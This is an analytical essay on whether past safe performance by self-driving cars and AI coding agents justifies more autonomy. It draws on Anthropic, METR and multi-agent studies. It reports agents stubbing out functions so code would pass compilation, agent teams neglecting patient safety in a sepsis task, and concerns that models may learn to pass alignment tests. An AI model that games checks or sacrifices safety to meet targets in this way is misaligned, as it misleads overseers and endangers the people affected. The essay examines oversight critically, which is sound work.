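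The crash comparison misses some failures. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software that December. No child was hurt, so none of these cases appears in the comparison. Later that month, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many requested confirmation from remote staff at once, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. Millions of miles of ordinary driving had not tested whether staff could help that many cars at the same time.

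Waymo would need to publish its snow results separately to show how the cars do in snow. Suppose they drove a million miles on snow and had injury crashes at ten times their usual rate. That would add about seven crashes to the existing 183, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles.

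## The same argument for AI agents

Waymo can at least list the conditions its cars haven't faced, because they drive on mapped roads in a few cities. Such a list is much harder to write for an AI agent, whose job can change with every request.

An AI agent is a general-purpose model that takes many actions towards a goal by using tools, such as programs that run code, search files or send messages. When asked to repair a program, an ordinary chatbot replies with suggested code, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses a similar definition, sampled nearly a million actions by the company's customers' agents. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Agents' track record so far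 is therefore largely in programming.

### What people infer from the autonomy agents already have

Several statements from 2026 about AI agents resemble the arguments for autonomous weapons. They conclude, or nearly conclude, that wider autonomy is permissible, safe, or impossible to stop. Their precedents are earlier AI models and the freedom that users already give to agents.

The February study comes close to a claim about safety when Anthropic writes that "existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice", a difference it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence included its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5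 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes.

Anthropic warned that the last two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures how long a person would need and the other how long the agent ran. A bigger problem is that the agent fails half the time on five-hour tasks. Users who don't give it tasks that long may have judged it correctly, in which case the "overhang" is just sensible caution.

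Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for safety more directly. One of its claims is that "experience with prior Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely" in the newer ones. (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.)

The same month, Anthropic announced that an automated check, rather than the user, would by default review Claude Code's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) names four companies, including Adobe, where teams "already run auto mode" as the standard setting for real work. Citing these companies is like counting the militaries that own automatic guns, and shows only that some firms find the arrangement acceptable. But Anthropic also published test results, so its case doesn't depend on these customers.

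The claim that nobody can stop greater AI autonomy came from a user. In the March interview with Michael Horowitz, Schneider said he no longer approved each of Claude Code's actions and that "it's been totally fine so far". He went on to describe "something inevitable about more and more parts of your work being handed over", though he meant this partly as a warning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues instead that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by developers. Claude Code supports this view, because it asked users by default to approve each action until August, when Anthropic decided to change the default.

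### Work that a machine can check

A good record is most useful when a machine can check whether each new piece of work is right. The best-documented example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He estimates that translating the code, about 535,000 lines, would have taken three engineers a year. It took 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

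Sumner could check the agents' work without relying on their own reports. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old version and the new one. They make more than a million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed the whole suite on all six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted.

The checks contributed a great deal to this good record, along with the agents themselves. Two other copies of Claude had reviewed every line of the first full draft by the time the agents finished it, but Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet". The compiler later found about 16,000 errors, though Sumner had told the agents not to run it while they were writing. At first, 972 test files also failed.

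Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets one attempt in five wrong, a test misses one wrong attempt in 1,000, and the agent keeps trying until it passes. About one finished piece of work in 4,000 will be wrong. If the same agent moves to a job with no test, one piece in five will be wrong, 800 times as many.

Sumner counts 19 known faults that the translation introduced despite a million checks, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a placeholder in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects needed to store more than that, but evidently none of the tests did. Similarly, no Ariane 4 flight had produced the number that overflowed on Ariane 5.

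A check is also useful only if passing it means the job is done. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these because an empty function is valid code. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions.

Machine-checked proofs come closest to removing the need for trust. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. An agent that has proved 100 theorems this way is clearly good at mathematics, but this record doesn't show how often the agent is wrong when nothing checks it, because it leaves out the attempts the checker rejected.

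Contracts, diagnoses and investment plans have no equivalent test. Anthropic notes in a footnote that verifying an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A software test can reveal a mistake within minutes, while a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later. People could automate some checks in these fields, such as whether a set of accounts adds up, and Bun would then be better evidence about those parts of the work.

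Retrying until the test passes also works only if someone can undo the mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and some of those may have been simulations. The low share is reassuring about how people use agents today, but it also means the record contains relatively little evidence about irreversible actions.

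### A clean record from a limited model

A model may have done no serious harm because it wasn't able to. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR agreed with Anthropic, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They call their review relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

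If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, their record won't apply to stronger models. When a clerk has never stolen from a safe but has never had the key, the employer knows little about what the clerk would do with it. The likeness premise requires a new model to share whatever made the old one safe, which in this case is a limitation that developers are working hard to remove.

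METR has also had trouble finding the limits of newer models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

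ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The argument from prior models is only one of four that Anthropic gives for why severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Another is an assessment of the new models themselves, which doesn't depend on precedent. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide to the next one.

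### Nine agents instead of one

A team of agents can also behave worse than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same programming tasks. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. The study tested five Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times.

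In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals, and the teams tended to compromise patient safety more than the budget.

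With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and about 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that had tested Mythos Preview teams only on the news task would have had little warning of how they would do at detecting sepsis.

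Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Adjusting for these behaviours across all five models shrank the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to about 4. This adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, and it explained less of the gap on the news task.

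Results from changing the teams also support this explanation. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. The researchers tested only Claude models. They also deliberately chose conflicting goals, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

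The Bun port also used many agents, but its test suite covered the whole program, and Sumner watched the work and decided when to merge it. The sepsis teams had nobody in that role unless the researchers added someone. The port's success is therefore weak evidence about a team in which each agent handles its own part and nobody tests the whole.

### People who approve almost everything

An agent's record also depends on who supervised it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, which would move users from in the loop to on the loop.

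That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

The data on approvals are less encouraging. In August Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which part of their behaviour it was studying. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command that couldn't actually run. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's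 automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This clearly shows how approval can become a habit. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been unusually careless. Still, combining their decisions with the automated check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. A critic who wants people to approve every action is defending a weak safeguard, at least for requests like these.

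However, the experiment compares the automated check with people who were doing a tedious job badly. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to a stream of small ones. It would be useful to compare the automated check with people who review only the important decisions.

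Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the new default, but less strongly than the experiment does. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

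### Earning trust in steps

Advocates of wider autonomy can reply that people earn trust gradually too. An employer may let a new accountant enter invoices, then approve small payments, then larger ones. If past success could never justify more responsibility, nobody would get a promotion. This is a good reply, and the Bun port shows how extending autonomy gradually can work.

| Step | Evidence gathered at that step |
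|---|---|
| Translate 3 files | Two copies of Claude compare each one with the original |
| Translate all 1,448 files | The compiler finds errors, and agents fix them |
| Merge the new code | The full test suite passes on six platforms |
| Offer a test release | Security reviews, automated tests with unusual inputs, and users' bug reports |
| Use it inside Claude Code | Measurements from users' computers |

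The last step was large. Willison (2026) observed in July that the Rust version appeared to be running on millions of devices. By then, the evidence went well beyond the successful translation of three files. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

This differs from precedent creep because people gather new evidence at each step, under the new conditions. If an agent has been fine so far, its user has some evidence about how it will handle more work of the same kind. But if the agent moves from a hobby project to a company's customer records, those earlier sessions should count for less, and the user should look for new evidence before giving it the same freedom.

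Anthropic's automated check has gone through two such steps. Before making it the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested it on coding work and studied real coding sessions, so the first step had relevant evidence. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said the check would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. It said it had used the earlier findings to strengthen the check across all its products, but that the published data were specific to Claude Code. Anthropic may have tested the other apps without publishing the results. If it didn't, the second step relied on precedent, and a check that is good at preventing database deletions may be worse at detecting an email to the wrong person.

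The comparison with an employee is also weaker when a developer replaces a model. The accountant who approves large payments is the same person who once entered invoices, but a new model may start with all the permissions that users gave to the old one. Someone therefore needs to test the new model before it gets those permissions, even if the task hasn't changed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have yet to agree on how to test whether more capable AI systems might try to weaken human control or take over. Companies report results on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A developer can still extend autonomy in small steps and watch for trouble. But if the available tests can't distinguish a safe model from one that has learned to pass them, more good results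 won't show that the next step is safe.
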